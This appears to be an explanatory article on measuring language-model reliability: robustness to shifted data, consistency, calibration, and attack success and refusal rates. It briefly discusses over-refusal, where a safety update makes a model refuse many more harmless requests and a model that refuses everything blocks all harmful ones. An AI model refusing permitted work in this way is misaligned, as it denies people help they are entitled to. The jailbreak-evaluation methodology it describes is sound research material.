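*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, an influential benchmark for measuring the performance gap between familiar and shifted data. It covers five tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and each task has one familiar dataset and three shifted ones.

On the review task, a T5-large model trained on Amazon product reviews scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews, 75.2% on sentences from film reviews, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a model. It scored 92.7% on IMDb, another set of film reviews, but IMDb has no neutral reviews, which makes the task easier. A gap between scores on two datasets can therefore reflect a difference in difficulty as well as unfamiliar text.

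The choice of datasets also affects the gap. For BOSS, Yuan and colleagues looked for shifted datasets whose text differed from that of the familiar dataset, and gave priority to those on which the trained model did worst. This makes BOSS a demanding test, but a large gap on it is partly a result of this selection and does not estimate how much performance would drop under a typical change of data.

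They then varied the models' size and training to see how the two scores move together. In most cases, shifted accuracy rose steadily with familiar accuracy, but more slowly, so better models had larger gaps between the two. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, shifted accuracy first fell and then rose as familiar accuracy improved, so a single straight trend line would give misleading values of effective robustness for this task.

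BOSS's familiar datasets are familiar only to models trained on them. Yuan and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, without training it on the Amazon reviews. It scored 85.6% on Amazon and an average of 73.3% on the three shifted datasets, a gap of 12 points compared with 33 for T5-large. The smaller gap could mean that GPT-3.5 Turbo generalises better, or that its training data already included text from all four datasets or from none of them.

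This problem affects most tests of distribution shift in language models, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two shifted datasets are out of distribution for the models it tests. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, creates shifted data by rewriting sentences in other styles, such as replacing "do" with "doth". But the training data of a model trained on a large collection of books probably includes plenty of Shakespeare, so such a test measures sensitivity to style, whether or not the style is new to the model.

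Training data can distort the clean score too. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* that models have seen some test questions during training, which inflates their scores. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 familiar questions right, 15 of them only because it remembers the answers. If it gets 75 right on a new test of equal difficulty, the whole 15-point gap comes from memory and its skill has not declined.

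Yuan and colleagues conclude that the only shift from the training data that anyone can confirm for a large language model is one of time, using data that appeared after the developer stopped collecting training text. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) splits 500 questions by each model's cutoff date. Without web search, DeepSeek R1 answered 67% of multiple-choice questions from before its cutoff correctly and 57% of those from after it, while a Claude Sonnet model's accuracy fell from 77% to 72%. On yes-or-no questions, however, both models did slightly better after the cutoff. The earlier and later questions are different, so differences in difficulty may explain some of these changes. Recent questions also don't always test new content, since they can cover material that has been in textbooks for decades.

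For most models, "out of distribution" can only mean "different from a named reference test". An evaluator can describe that difference, such as a change from product reviews to tweets, without claiming that the training data contained no tweets.

### Logic questions and computer code

Evaluators adapt these measures to particular tasks. Kumar and Mishra note that ReClor-plus and the similar LogiQA-plus, which contain logic questions, shuffle the answer options and also replace the right one with "none of the above". Unlike shuffling, this replacement changes the task, because the model has to reject every other option instead of picking the most plausible one.

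In *LANTERN* (2026), which tested mostly small models, this kind of replacement reduced accuracy more than any other change, including typing errors. Some of the loss may come from unfamiliarity with the format. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) reports 32.0% accuracy on questions where "None of the above choices" was the correct answer. Accuracy was 40.9% when the prompt included an example with that answer and 13.7% when it did not. Reports of a drop on such questions should therefore describe the examples in the prompt.

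*A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) made "none of the above" the correct answer to every question in five shuffled versions of an exam. The models received each question separately, so they could not spot the pattern. Human test-takers would have spotted it, so there was no human score for comparison.

A related test removes the correct option and checks whether the model says that none fits. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), the instructions allowed the answer "none", but eleven models still chose a wrong option between 12% and 97.5% of the time. In the same paper, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.3% on RACE, a reading comprehension test, and 67.4% with the passages removed, so much of its clean accuracy evidently does not require reading the text.

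For code, the usual clean score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a model's first program passes all the tests. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) uses robust pass@k, which takes the worst result over several altered prompts.

*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) defines another measure, robust accuracy, which looks only at the tasks that the model originally solved. It equals n/r, where r is the number of altered tasks whose originals the model solved and n is the number of those that it still solves. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original tasks and 60 of the altered ones, including five whose originals it had failed. Its retention ratio is 60/80, or 75%, but its robust accuracy is 55/80, or about 69%. Robust accuracy excludes the five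 new successes, so it better measures how much of a model's existing ability survives.

Altered coding instructions do not always have a right answer. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) found that ambiguous task descriptions reduced pass@1 by 25–30% on average and incomplete ones by 20–25%. With contradictory descriptions, GPT-4's score fell from 73.8% to 6.7%. But no program can satisfy a description that asks for a list in both ascending and descending order. A good programmer would ask which order the customer wants, and a model that did the same would score zero on this test.

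### Attack success and refusal rates

Attack success rate is the usual measure of a model's performance under deliberate attack. An evaluator collects harmful requests, applies an attack to each, and has a judge (a person or another program) decide whether the model's response is harmful. The rate is the share of responses judged harmful, so lower is better.

An evaluator needs to measure a model's refusal rate on both harmful requests, where it should be high, and harmless ones, where it should be low. Either rate alone is easy to perfect. A model that refuses everything, for example, blocks every harmful request. Suppose a safety update raises refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 98% and of harmless ones from 3% to 15%. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, the updated model refuses eight more harmful requests and 1,188 more harmless ones. To measure robustness, the evaluator would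 repeat both tests under stress, for instance by adding typing errors to the requests.

An attack can fail even when the model does not refuse, because the output may be nonsense that is of no use to the attacker. The attack success rate can therefore be low even when the refusal rate is zero.

Published attack success rates are often not comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

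The number of attempts is a common reason for failing the first condition. Despite its name, the rate usually counts the harmful requests for which an attack worked, not the individual attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single attempt but 98% for 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study, which compared two attack methods on the same model, gave one method 392 responses per request to choose from and the other only one. The study reported success rates of 89% for the first method and 31% for the second, but because the number of responses differed, the comparison does not establish which method is more effective.

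Repeating a request can greatly increase the chance of getting at least one harmful response, even without an attack. For Llama 2 7B, an older model, the published rate of harmful responses to 160 unaltered requests was 31% with one try each. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried each request 50 times, 83% of the requests produced at least one response judged harmful. The best of 17 attack methods in the original study had a rate of 88%, although that study used a different judge.

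Tests also differ in how harmful their requests are. The same set of 160 included "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?", which a model can answer without doing harm. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's rules, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answers such requests gets a worse score for being helpful. A low rate on one set and a high rate on another may simply mean that the sets contain different proportions of truly harmful requests.

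Finally, the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate}=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models actually succeed half the time and a judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different errors on each model. It labels 76% of successful attacks (t) and 16% of failed attacks (f) on the first model as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Judges' error rates also differ between models in practice. For example, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harmful behaviour.

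Using the same judge for every model does not fix this, and neither does checking its overall accuracy. The evaluator has to have people label a sample of responses from each model and estimate t and f separately. Rearranging the formula then gives a corrected rate,

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{t-f},$$

which is 50% for both models in the example.

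## Consistency of answers

A model that scores 80% every time it takes a test may get a different 80% of the questions right each time. Consistency metrics detect this by comparing the model's answers with one another instead of with an answer key. Researchers also use "consistency" more loosely. *Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues*, an online survey, applies it to models that contradict themselves on related questions or change an answer when a user disagrees. The common metrics cover only a model's repeated answers to the same request or to equivalent requests.

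### Five answers to one question

Suppose an evaluator asks the train question in five equivalent wordings, and a model chooses B, B, B, C and B. Response consistency is the proportion of answers that match the most common one, here four out of five, or 0.8. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) calls this measure the maximum consistency rate.

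The consistency rate, which they also define, is the share of pairs of answers that agree. Five answers form ten pairs. The C disagrees with each of the four Bs, so six pairs agree and the rate is 0.6. If $n_a$ of the n answers are a, the two formulas are

$$\text{response consistency}=\frac{\max_a n_a}{n},\qquad \text{consistency rate}=\frac{\sum_a \binom{n_a}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}},$$

where $\binom{n}{2}=n(n-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. The formula that Zhao and colleagues print counts every pair twice in the numerator and once in the denominator. Taken literally, it would give 1.2 here, so anyone who implements it should count each pair once.

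Strict agreement is 1 if all the answers match and 0 otherwise, so in this example it is 0. Hanna and Feng used this standard when they rotated the answer options for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Strict agreement falls as the evaluator adds wordings. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being B and a 10% chance of being C, all the answers match 59% of the time with five wordings and 35% of the time with ten. The expected consistency rate is 0.82 in both cases, so it is better for comparing tests with different numbers of wordings. It still depends on the number of answer options, because random guesses match in 25% of pairs with four options and 10% with ten.

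### Repeated success and repeated failure

Evaluators of agents usually repeat the same task and record only whether each run succeeded. Suppose the five answers above came from five runs of one prompt and B is correct, so the success rate p is 0.8. Rabanser and colleagues start from the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest (0.25) when p is one half. They divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1:

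$$\text{outcome consistency}=1-\frac{p(1-p)}{0.25}=(2p-1)^2.$$

This gives 0.36 for the example. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since (2 × 0 − 1)² is also 1. Rabanser and colleagues want the metric to be independent of accuracy. They point out that an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks is much easier to manage than one with a 60% chance of solving each task. With the first agent, a company can find out which tasks to give to a person.

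Pass^k (read "pass hat k") does reward success. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, define it as the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, their estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. For the example, pass^2 is 6/10, or 0.6. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, and on average this shortcut overestimates the true value.

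Here are all five metrics for several sets of answers, where B is correct:

| Answers | Response consistency | Consistency rate | Strict agreement | Outcome consistency | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, B, B, C, B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| B, B, B, C, C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| B, B, B, C, D | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| C, C, C, C, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the consistency rate distinguishes a model that repeats a mistake from one that makes two different mistakes, but only pass^2 penalises a model for always being wrong.

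Some agents fail consistently in practice. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 (the share of tasks solved in all three attempts) of zero on one type of task, and the failures recurred across attempts. On another type, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, the share solved in at least one of three attempts. It therefore solved each task either three times or not at all, so its outcome consistency on that type would be 1 regardless of how many tasks it failed.

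Measuring outcome consistency also takes more runs than evaluators usually do. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because successes and failures rarely split evenly by chance, and in five runs they cannot. Scores from five runs are therefore not comparable with scores from twenty.

Recent results show large differences between models in pass^k. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. The two models therefore differed by about 9 points in average success and about 30 points in pass^20.

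These figures also show that Claude Opus 5's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. If the model had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%. The actual figure is much higher because the model solves nearly half of the tasks almost every time. For comparison, Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%.

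An average over tasks can still hide changes in individual tasks, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) supplements pass^k with paired statistical tests of each task. If an update makes an agent reliable on ten tasks and unreliable on ten others, pass^k may stay the same, but a customer who relies on one of the second ten will notice the agent failing more often.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found low outcome consistency in all 15 models they tested. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model knows more ways to approach a task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is the same.

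### Comparing free text

Exact match works for comparing multiple-choice answers, but free-text answers can express the same thing in different words, such as "2 hours 35 minutes" and "155 minutes". The evaluator therefore needs a test for semantic consistency, or agreement in meaning. The common methods replace the exact match in the consistency rate with a similarity score for each pair of answers.

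An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and software can measure how close two embeddings are. This takes little compute, but two embeddings can be close partly because the texts share a subject. "The journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes" and "The journey takes 2 hours 53 minutes" would probably have very similar embeddings, although they contradict each other. The evaluator also has to choose a similarity threshold above which two answers count as the same.

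An entailment model estimates whether one statement follows from another. An evaluator can use it to treat two answers as equivalent only if each follows from the other. "It takes 2 hours 35 minutes" implies "It takes more than two hours", but not the reverse, so these answers would not count as equivalent. The method suits short factual answers better than long ones, where a single extra detail in one answer breaks the equivalence.

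A judge model receives two answers and instructions for comparing them. Zhao and colleagues chose this method because they considered embeddings too limited. They wrote 10 paraphrases of each of 490 questions and had GPT-4 label pairs of answers as the same or contradictory. Under their instructions, answers had to match exactly for questions with fixed answers, but only had to be similar in meaning for tasks such as writing a title. Changing the instructions could therefore change a model's score.

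Judge models are also expensive to run, since 10 answers to each of 490 questions make 22,050 pairs to compare. Their judgments can also be inconsistent. A judge may match answer 1 with answer 2, and answer 2 with answer 3, but not answer 1 with answer 3. We can still calculate the consistency rate from such judgments, but response consistency becomes ambiguous because it requires the answers to fall into separate groups.

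### SCORE

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), an evaluation framework from NVIDIA, is the most systematic test of consistency on standard benchmarks. It covers nine open models released in 2024 and three datasets: MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions with up to ten options), AGIEval (2,340 questions from standardized exams with up to five options) and MATH (5,000 competition problems with free-form answers).

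The evaluators varied one condition at a time. In one test, they gave the models each question with ten different prompts. In another, they kept the prompt fixed and used five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7. For the multiple-choice datasets, they also reordered the options so that the correct answer was always A, then always B, and so on. They reported the range of accuracy and the consistency rate for each test. For MATH, they used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions.

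These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Mean accuracy over ten prompts | Consistency rate, ten prompts | Consistency rate, reordered options | Consistency rate, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.8% | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.7% | 72.0% | 76.6% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.1% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 47.9% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
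| Qwen2 7B | 41.3% | 49.1% | 65.9% | 92.5% |

Llama 3.1 70B was 6.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 70B over the ten prompts, but their consistency rates differed by only 1.2 points. A developer who looked only at consistency would have seen little improvement between the two versions.

A model's accuracy can stay stable while its answers change. Over the five seeds, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B stayed between 72.6% and 72.9%, but it gave the same answer every time on only 73.4% of the questions. Changes from wrong to right answers nearly offset changes from right to wrong, and some changes were from one wrong answer to another.

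Qwen2 7B had the highest consistency rate across seeds, although more than half of its answers were wrong. Its rate fell from 92.5% to 49.1% when the prompt varied instead of the seed, so repeating a single prompt would have greatly overstated its consistency. However, some of the ten prompts tell the model to think step by step and others don't, so part of the disagreement comes from a change of method rather than just wording.

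Reordering the options can also reveal a preference for particular letters. On AGIEval, the accuracy of Mistral Nemo 12B ranged from 35.9% to 65.1% depending on which letter marked the correct answer. An ordinary test, with correct answers spread over all the letters, would produce a score between these two and would not reveal the preference.

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measured response consistency for models from four open families at temperature 0. Consistency averaged 0.94 after synonym substitution, 0.91 after paraphrasing, 0.81 after format changes and 0.80 after replacing the option letters with numbers or symbols. It was lower on surveys of opinions and values (0.79) than on questions with a correct answer (0.85), so a single reply to a political questionnaire is weak evidence of a stable political leaning.

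Kamal and colleagues' lowest figure, 0.41 for reordered options, warrants more caution. They describe converting substituted labels back to the original letters, but not doing the same for shuffled options. If they compared only the letters, a model that always chose the same content would appear inconsistent.

More recent models can be quite consistent on well-defined tasks. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested how well models extract experimental details, such as temperature, from 18 research articles. With a detailed prompt written by experts, the top three models were right in all five runs on 87.7% of the items. This is a stricter standard than SCORE's consistency rate, because all five answers must match and be right.

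### Wording, sampling and hardware

When a model answers a reworded question differently, the cause may be random sampling or rounding in the hardware rather than the new wording. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that sampling and rounding need different remedies. Fixing the random seed controls the sampling, but controlling the rounding requires changes to the software that serves the model.

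To isolate the rounding effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Response consistency by exact match is below 0.08, although the responses agreed on the facts at the point where they first diverged.

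Rounding can also change whether an answer is right, especially when the model reasons at length. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these set-ups. With the more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, the standard deviation with BF16 was about one point.

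In one example, the model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, but in another the two were almost equal and "have" came out ahead. Yuan and colleagues recommend the 32-bit format for a single run at temperature 0. Otherwise, they suggest using random sampling over several runs and reporting the results with error bars.

One explanation for rounding differences is that parallel calculations finish in a varying order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on the same chip gave identical results. It attributes the differences to changes in batch size instead. An experiment with twelve set-ups deliberately varied both batch size and hardware, so its results are compatible with both explanations.

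When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant calculations with versions that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the new versions increased the time needed for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), later work in the serving software SGLang reduced the slowdown from about 62% to 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for reproducible output could slow down every other request in its batch, cutting total output by 56%. The paper suggests that this is why providers mostly use the method for debugging and verification.

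*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that review scientific papers, tested the effect of rewording the prompt, using repeated runs of the original prompt as a baseline. The minor flaws that the software extracted from the reviews overlapped by 0.751 between the reworded and original prompts, but by only 0.683 between two runs of the original prompt. Without this baseline, a reader might have blamed the rewording for differences that occur even when the prompt stays the same.

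Many published figures mix these causes. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could but left reasoning models at their default settings, so low outcome consistency in those models may come from sampling as well as hardware. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and words its messages differently each time, so pass^k scores partly reflect variation in wording.

### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring

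Studies such as SCORE suggest that models are quite sensitive to prompt wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and the answer format but not the question. They then compared conventional scoring with scoring by a judge model that had the correct answer and decided whether the response matched it.

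The scoring method sometimes made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% over the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

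Conventional scoring on these multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options instead of evaluating its written answer. These probabilities can change with the template even if the written answer would stay the same. On MATH, where the conventional method already recognised equivalent expressions, the judge made hardly any difference. This supports the explanation that poor scoring, rather than the mere absence of a judge, caused the instability.

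The argument applies less directly to SCORE, which evaluates the models' written answers. But SCORE's software looks for a fixed phrase, "The best answer is", followed by a letter. One of the ten prompts tells the model to reply with only a single letter and also to end with that phrase. Accuracy fell sharply for every model on this prompt, and Nalbandyan and colleagues excluded it from their further analysis without explaining the drop. A model that replied with only a letter may have left out the phrase the software needed, and would have had no room to reason before answering.

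SCORE's results on MATH are harder to attribute to scoring, because the software accepted equivalent expressions. Llama 3.1 405B still had a consistency rate of only 69.8% across the ten prompts, but the rate was 68.0% when only the seed changed. The model's answers were therefore unstable, but these results do not show that prompt wording was the cause.

Hua and colleagues' own data also show that individual answers change more than average accuracy does. They had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

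They interpret the 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact. Agreement over twelve templates is a demanding standard, since about 27% of questions would be affected at least once even if each template independently had only a 2.6% chance of changing the result. But when a person asks a difficult question in one particular way, there is a 48% chance that some other template would have changed whether the answer was right, and that is not a minimal impact.

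The two sides largely measure different things. Hua and colleagues make a good case that average accuracy and model rankings are fairly stable across prompt templates when the scoring is sound, but they do not show that a model gives each user the same answer. Their templates also do not change the wording of the question itself, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of typing errors or rewording.

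### When variety is useful

High consistency is not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would not be very useful if it produced the same ideas every time. Nalbandyan and colleagues argue that answers should not depend on the random seed, but they make exceptions for film recommendations and paraphrasing. Developers who want more variety can raise the temperature.

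Even in creative tasks, some properties of the answer should stay fixed. If a customer asks for three names for a bakery, the names can differ from run to run, but there should always be three, and none should belong to a competitor. An evaluator can measure consistency on those requirements and ignore other differences between the names.

Varied answers also help when something can check the results. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.9% in all 20 (pass^20). For a programming task with reliable automatic tests, a developer could generate 20 programs and keep one that passes. For a refund or a hotel booking, the first attempt may already have moved money or cancelled a room, so pass^k is more relevant.

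Opinions differ on whether consistency is good when the answer is wrong. Nalbandyan and colleagues suggest that, of two equally accurate models, the one that repeats the same mistakes is arguably preferable. A developer can find and fix a mistake more easily if it happens every time. But a user who asks again to check an answer will get the same mistake, whereas a different answer would have shown that the first might be wrong.

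## Calibration of confidence

Asking a model the same question several times shows whether its answers are stable, but a user with a single answer also needs to know how likely it is to be right. Confidence is an estimate of that probability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. Its confidence has good discrimination if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones, and a model can have either quality without the other.

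### Where confidence comes from

The most direct source of a confidence score is the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model answering the train question gives the letter B a probability of 0.72, the other three letters 0.18 in total, and all other tokens 0.10. Dividing 0.72 by the four letters' total of 0.90 gives a confidence of 0.80 in B.

Measuring confidence from token probabilities works best when the answer is a single token and the model gives it immediately. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that has just written in its reasoning that the answer should be C will almost certainly choose C next, whether or not C is right. With free-text answers, the model divides its probability between equivalent wordings such as "2 hours 35 minutes" and "155 minutes". Some commercial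 services do not disclose token probabilities.

An evaluator can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, but the result depends on the prompt. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested o3 on GSM8K, then added a request to explain the confidence score. Although o3 never wrote the explanation, its average confidence rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%. Accuracy stayed at about 97%.

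It also matters when a model is asked for its confidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model estimate its chances before it attempted each problem, whereas Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their work afterwards. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

The third source of confidence is agreement between samples. If a model answers B in four of five runs, its confidence in B is 0.8. Han and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this score is better calibrated than a percentage stated by the model on short factual questions, but they estimate that it takes 100 times the compute on hard reasoning problems. Like any measure of consistency, it also cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

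Few studies compare these sources of confidence on the same answers. Michael and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated percentages for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, and found similar calibration errors. The stated percentages were often slightly better calibrated, and the token probabilities tended to be higher. The models reasoned in writing before answering, so the comparison is weak evidence about token probabilities for immediate answers.

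Evaluators must also decide how to handle cases where a model gives no usable answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts a refusal on a four-option question as a random guess with 25% confidence. The researchers argue that leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. Michael and colleagues left out unusable responses and then kept only the questions that every model had answered, which reduced one set of law-school logic problems from 230 questions to 86.

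### Three scores for the same 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|a_b-\bar c_b\big|,$$

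where N is the number of answers, and bin b contains $n_b$ answers with accuracy $a_b$ and average confidence $\bar c_b$. In the example, the first bin has an accuracy of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.9, while the second has 0.6 for both. The calibration error is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

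$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 0.6, the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36. The average over all 100 answers is 0.222.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The curve shows how many right and wrong answers a user would accept at every possible confidence threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example has 69 right and 31 wrong answers, which form 2,139 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 720 pairs and the same confidence in 1,059, so

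$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{720+\tfrac12\times 1059}{2139}\approx 0.58.$$

A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Rabanser and colleagues' formula, as printed, counts ties as zero, so it would give 0.34 here.

Two alternative models give the same 69 right answers. The first assigns a confidence of 0.69 to every answer. The second is the original model after a developer has changed every confidence of 0.9 to 0.75, the actual accuracy of those answers.

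| | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| Always 0.69 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 replaced by 0.75 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

A model that assigns 0.69 confidence to every answer has zero calibration error and a better Brier score than the original, but its confidence does not help users decide which answers to check. Low calibration error therefore does not show that confidence is informative. The last row shows that the original model was easy to fix, because answers with the higher confidence value were more often correct and the value was merely too high. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because relabelling the values cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests of agents, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination did not improve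 consistently.

### Bins and scoring rules

The choice of bins can hide a calibration error or create one. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.81 and gets 45 right, then gives 50 with a confidence of 0.89 and gets 40 right. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the calibration error is 0. Two narrower bins would show that both sets of answers are off by 0.09 and that the more confident answers are less accurate. Errors can cancel between groups of people in the same way, although correcting calibration for each group can conflict with giving the groups equal error rates.

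Very narrow bins have the opposite problem of overstating calibration error. If every bin contains one answer, a perfectly calibrated model that assigns each answer a confidence of 0.7 is off by 0.3 when it is right and by 0.7 when it is wrong, so its calibration error would be about 0.42. Khaitan and colleagues used five bins for 87 problems, and the top bin contained a single problem. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten bins but also reported a smoothed version of the measure, which avoids sharp boundaries.

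Some benchmarks report root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, giving large gaps more weight. The 100 answers have an RMS error of 0.12 and an ordinary calibration error of 0.09, so the two measures are not interchangeable. Han and colleagues' figures for o3 are RMS errors.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the model reports p, the expected score is

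$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when p equals q. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 70% confidence and 0.25 if it reports 90%. Calibration error is not a proper scoring rule, because a model can reach zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, regardless of how likely it is to get each one right.

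The other term, q(1 − q), depends on how uncertain the outcomes are, so the Brier score does not measure calibration alone. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare models with a baseline of 0.1875, the score for guessing randomly on four-option questions with 25% confidence every time. Five of their 15 models did worse, which they treat as a sign of poor calibration. But a model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated and would score 0.25. A model can therefore fail to beat the baseline because its accuracy is middling and its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

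### Answering only some of the questions

In selective prediction, a system gives only the answers above a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. The evaluator plots the error rate of the given answers against coverage, the share of questions answered. For the 100 answers above, the error rate is 31% at full coverage and 25% at 60% coverage, when the system gives only the answers with a confidence of 0.9. For the model that assigns every answer a confidence of 0.69, the error rate is 31% on average at any coverage.

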